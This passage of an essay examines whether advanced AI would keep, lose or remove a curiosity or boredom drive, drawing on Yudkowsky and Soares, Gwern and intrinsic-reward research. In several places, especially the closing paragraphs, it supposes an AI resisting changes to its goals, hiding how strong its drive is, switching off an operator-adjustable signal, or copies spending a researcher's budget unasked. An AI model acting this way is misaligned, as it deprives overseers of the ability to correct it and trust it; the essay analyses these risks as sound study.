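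In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a similar sequence in the brain, which starts out flexible but inefficient, with many local connections, and later becomes efficient, with fewer, stronger and longer ones. This makes a childhood phase for AI more plausible, but it doesn't show that curiosity has to fade when the phase ends.

There is better evidence that the drive helps at the start. *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, compares robots learning to follow instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Robots with a reward for curiosity learned significantly faster, especially on complex tasks like this one, which requires finding the right shape and colour, moving to it and pushing it the right way. Faster learning doesn't show that the robots needed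 the reward to learn, and this kind of comparison can't show whether they still needed it once trained.

### Calculating what information is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable AI could replace curiosity with direct estimates of the value of information. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that curiosity is one of many ways to find valuable information, and that making such estimates is probably the most efficient.

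The AI waiting for its researcher might have found a laboratory that charges £1,000. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that another laboratory charges £700, looking up that price is worth £60 on average, so the AI should do it if the effort costs less.

Some discoveries are harder to anticipate, as when a curious person digs up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could study past cases in which curiosity paid off and work out which kinds of oddity are worth checking. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging took little effort. If one in every 200 odd files had saved the researcher £400, opening the next one would be worth about £2, even though the AI didn't know what was in it.

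They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, and students often find the far more useful mathematics of lightning boring.

Exact calculations of this kind are usually intractable, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. If an AI needs ten minutes of thought to decide whether a one-minute file is worth reading, it would do better to open every new file. This rule would look like a novelty drive, but the AI could drop it once new files stopped being useful.

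### Cheesecake until the end of time

Yudkowsky and Soares use cheesecake to show how an AI could explore thoroughly without getting bored. They imagine a superintelligence with a billion galaxies to use that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice, until further improvements became negligible. Then it would switch abruptly to the tastiest kind and eat only that until the end of time.

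A small model shows how such a switch can come about. Let every new recipe score between 0 and 1 for taste, with all scores equally likely, and let *x* be the best score so far. A new recipe scores 0.5 on average, so trying one costs *x* − 0.5 at that meal. The chance that it beats the best is 1 − *x*, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − *x*)/2. With *N* meals left afterwards, one more trial is worthwhile if

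*N*(1 − *x*)²/2 > *x* − 0.5

An eater whose best recipe scores 0.9 should try another if it has more than 80 meals left. If its best recipe scores 0.99, it should try another only with more than 9,800 meals left, and at 0.999 only with nearly a million. An eater with a million meals ahead would therefore try new recipes until it found one scoring about 0.999, which takes about a thousand trials on average, and then eat that recipe for the remaining 999,000 or so meals.

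A weak novelty drive would make little difference. If the eater also earned a count bonus of *b*/√*n* for the *n*th meal of each kind, it might rotate among its favourites for a while. But it loses about 0.5 in taste when it tries a new recipe, so once the search was over, it would not try another if *b* were less than 0.5.

The example works only if the eater's tastes stay the same and a known recipe stays as good as it was. If ingredients changed, the eater would have a reason to search again. The lack of boredom also does not make this AI safe, since it uses up a billion galaxies to make cake. Yudkowsky would hardly welcome that future, since *In Praise of Boredom* names boredom as one of the three most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness.

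### Whether training would produce the drive

Even an AI that could do without a novelty drive might acquire one in training. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that curiosity emerges only where it helps a learner get more reward. On his account, the world must contain enough novelty that the learner can't just memorise a solution, but not so much that what it discovers is useless. The learner must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough for a discovery to be worth the effort of finding it.

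Gwern thinks many AI systems will not meet these conditions. A kitten practises pouncing because an adult cat that pounced so clumsily would starve, and because nobody can copy a skilled adult's brain into a kitten. But the makers of a robot cat can copy a trained network into every new body, where it needs only seconds or minutes to adjust to slightly different legs. If that isn't enough, all the robots can pool their raw experience. They can also learn from simulations and from recordings of people, who have already tried many bad ideas.

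Exploration can then move from the individual to the group. In a method called posterior sampling, each copy picks one hypothesis at random, with likelier ones picked more often, and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. If the group believes one route has a 90 per cent chance of being fastest and another has a 10 per cent chance, about 90 of 100 copies take the first and ten take the second. The group learns about both routes, although no copy is curious about either. Gwern compares the copies to fanatics who follow one theory to success or destruction.

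This suits robot cats, since each can try a different pounce and a failed one does little harm. It suits the researcher's AI much less well, because a hundred copies would share her one budget and reputation. A copy committed to the theory that she wouldn't mind could spend the money before the others learned anything. Exploration by the group can therefore still be dangerous even if no individual copy is curious.

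Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested part of Gwern's claim. They trained agents to cope with unfamiliar environments and rewarded them only for doing well, and the agents explored without any bonus for curiosity. When the researchers removed either the regularities that made past experience useful or the agents' memory, the agents no longer explored.

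The result supports Gwern's view that reward alone can produce curious behaviour, and that the behaviour depends on its usefulness. It is weaker evidence about what the agents want. Removing memory or regularities shows what exploration depends on, but an agent could still come to value exploring for its own sake after long practice in a world where exploring brought reward. One could test this by making exploration useless to a fully trained agent, without removing its memory, and measuring how soon it stopped exploring.

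Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a capable AI might keep a drive for novelty. They suggest that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information, and that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. They doubt the result would closely resemble human curiosity. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they add that an AI that did get bored would not be bored by the same things as a person.

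A reader of Soares's earlier post objected that a superintelligence may be able to produce curious behaviour by planning, but an AI has to become superintelligent first. Curiosity lets a learner improve through free play while it is still too weak to make such plans. This fits Byrnes's account of an AI's childhood. It also makes an early curiosity drive fairly likely in any system that has to learn mostly from its own experience, though systems that start with a vast stock of human writing need the drive less.

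### Whether an AI would remove the drive

An AI that could change its own motives would decide whether to do so using the motives it already had. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to make it pursue happiness instead. The AI correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards and never want to go back, but it refuses because it also predicts that it would make fewer cubes. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made her care only about titanium cubes, even though she would be thankful for it afterwards.

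By the same reasoning, an AI with no taste for novelty wouldn't give itself one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and someone on the drug might keep opening and closing the door without ever driving off.

The same argument implies that an AI would keep a taste for novelty it already has. Suppose an AI is planning its next 100 hours and currently values each hour of work at one point and each hour of new puzzles at two. With its novelty drive, it would work for 80 hours and spend 20 on puzzles, for a total of 120 points. Without the drive, it would work for all 100 hours and get only 100 points, so it keeps the drive. An agent this protective of its goals would also refuse the gradual changes of character that might save one of Williams's immortals from boredom.

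If the drive instead pushes the AI towards puzzles it doesn't value, the 20 hours are worth nothing to it, and keeping the drive is worth 80 points against 100 for removing it. The AI is like a smoker who would gladly take a pill to end the craving. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in people, the impulse to investigate is separate from the machinery that enjoys and approves of it. A machine could have one without the other. This explains how they can hold that agents protect their goals and also expect an AI with a basic curiosity drive to replace it with a calculation. They make an exception for an AI that prefers to investigate in an emotional way.

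Boredom seems more likely than curiosity to be a nuisance, since many people are proud of their curiosity but few like being bored. A bored AI that wanted only to lower its boredom signal could find something new to do, or it could disable the signal, much as someone might take the battery out of a noisy smoke alarm. Disabling it would be unwise if nothing else stopped the AI from repeating a failed search for weeks of subjective time, so a careful AI would get a substitute working first.

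The AI could also test the change by running a copy of itself without the drive. At 100 times human speed, the copy could do 800 hours of thinking overnight, and the original could compare the copy's results with its own in the morning. An AI that wanted only good work might be persuaded to give up the drive, but one that loved novelty would count the puzzles the copy had skipped as a loss.

All this assumes the AI can find the drive and remove it. In a trained network, the drive may be spread over billions of parameters that also do other things, so removing it could damage abilities the AI needs. The AI might then tolerate the drive for a long time if it were only a mild nuisance.

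### What a designer could set

The simplest compromise between a permanent drive and none is Byrnes's, in which the reward for novelty fades. *MetaCURE* (2020) describes a related method for agents that learn many tasks. Early in training, the intrinsic reward works like general curiosity about the environment, and later it favours information that helps the agent identify its current task.

It is hard to time how the reward fades. If it disappears before the AI has learned a good substitute, the AI may settle for poor methods and be slow to notice if the world changes afterwards. If the reward's weight halves every million steps, it falls below a thousandth of its starting value after ten million steps, which take about 12 days at ten steps a second and less than three hours at a thousand. A designer therefore has to match the schedule to what the AI has learned rather than to the calendar.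 Fading the reward also doesn't automatically erase habits the AI has already learned from it.

*Satiation* would let the drive switch off once the AI had met enough new things, as thirst does after a drink. In *faul_sname's Shortform*, the forum user faul_sname contrasts agents like this, whose various drives turn on only when something needs rebalancing, with agents that pursue one big goal without limit. But the designer would have to decide how much novelty is enough and how fast the need returns. An AI that needs ten new things for every 24 hours of thought would need 1,000 per calendar day if it ran 100 times faster than a human. An AI that plans ahead might also try to secure its future supply of novelty.

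A designer could instead pause the drive during work that requires steady attention. The AI would then miss discoveries that a bored worker might make by chance. If it were rewarded for novelty only when no task was waiting, it would also have an incentive to rush its tasks or avoid new ones.

The last option is to limit how much novelty can count against other goals. Someone has to choose the limit, and *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient* (2018) criticises earlier methods for making designers set the weight of the intrinsic reward by hand. Limiting the reward for each step also doesn't limit the total reward from an endless supply of new things.

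Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a way round this. They divide the value of an agent's position into the value of the information it has gathered and the value of its physical situation. A novelty reward helps when it follows these values and misleads when it doesn't. Their method assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to the agent's situation, including what it has learned so far. The extra reward for a step is

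*γ*Φ(after) − Φ(before)

where *γ* sets how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Without discounting, *γ* is 1, and the rewards along any route add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start.

If Φ is five times the share of 10,000 folders that the AI has opened, each new folder earns 0.0005 and all 10,000 together earn 5. Reopening a folder earns nothing. If the AI forgot a folder and Φ fell, it would lose 0.0005, then earn the same amount back by opening the folder again. A count bonus has no such ceiling, because *n* visits to a single folder earn roughly 2*b*√*n* in total.

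Lidayan and colleagues prove that if an agent is learning how to learn, rewards of this form can't lead it to sacrifice its real reward for the bonus. For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove a similar result when the potential can only rise and has an upper limit. They demonstrated the method on a simple gambling task and the MountainCar simulation, so its usefulness in a large, open world is less certain. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) pursues the same aim for more complex rewards that depend on the agent's history. Both approaches protect whatever reward the designer has specified, including a badly chosen one, so neither makes the main task safe.

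Some designers would not want these protections. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes Musk as preferring a curious AI to one with explicitly programmed morals, partly because programmers would have to decide whose morals to use. His plan works only if the AI keeps caring about what is interesting, so it would fail if the drive faded to zero or was capped.

A designer who wants to limit the drive would be wise to do so early. An AI that already valued novelty for its own sake could regard a later reduction much as the cube-maker regards happiness, and so have a reason to resist it or hide how strong the drive was. The designer could avoid this by keeping the drive outside the AI's own goals, as a signal that operators can adjust. But the AI would then have no wish to preserve the signal, and might switch it off while the designer was still relying on it.
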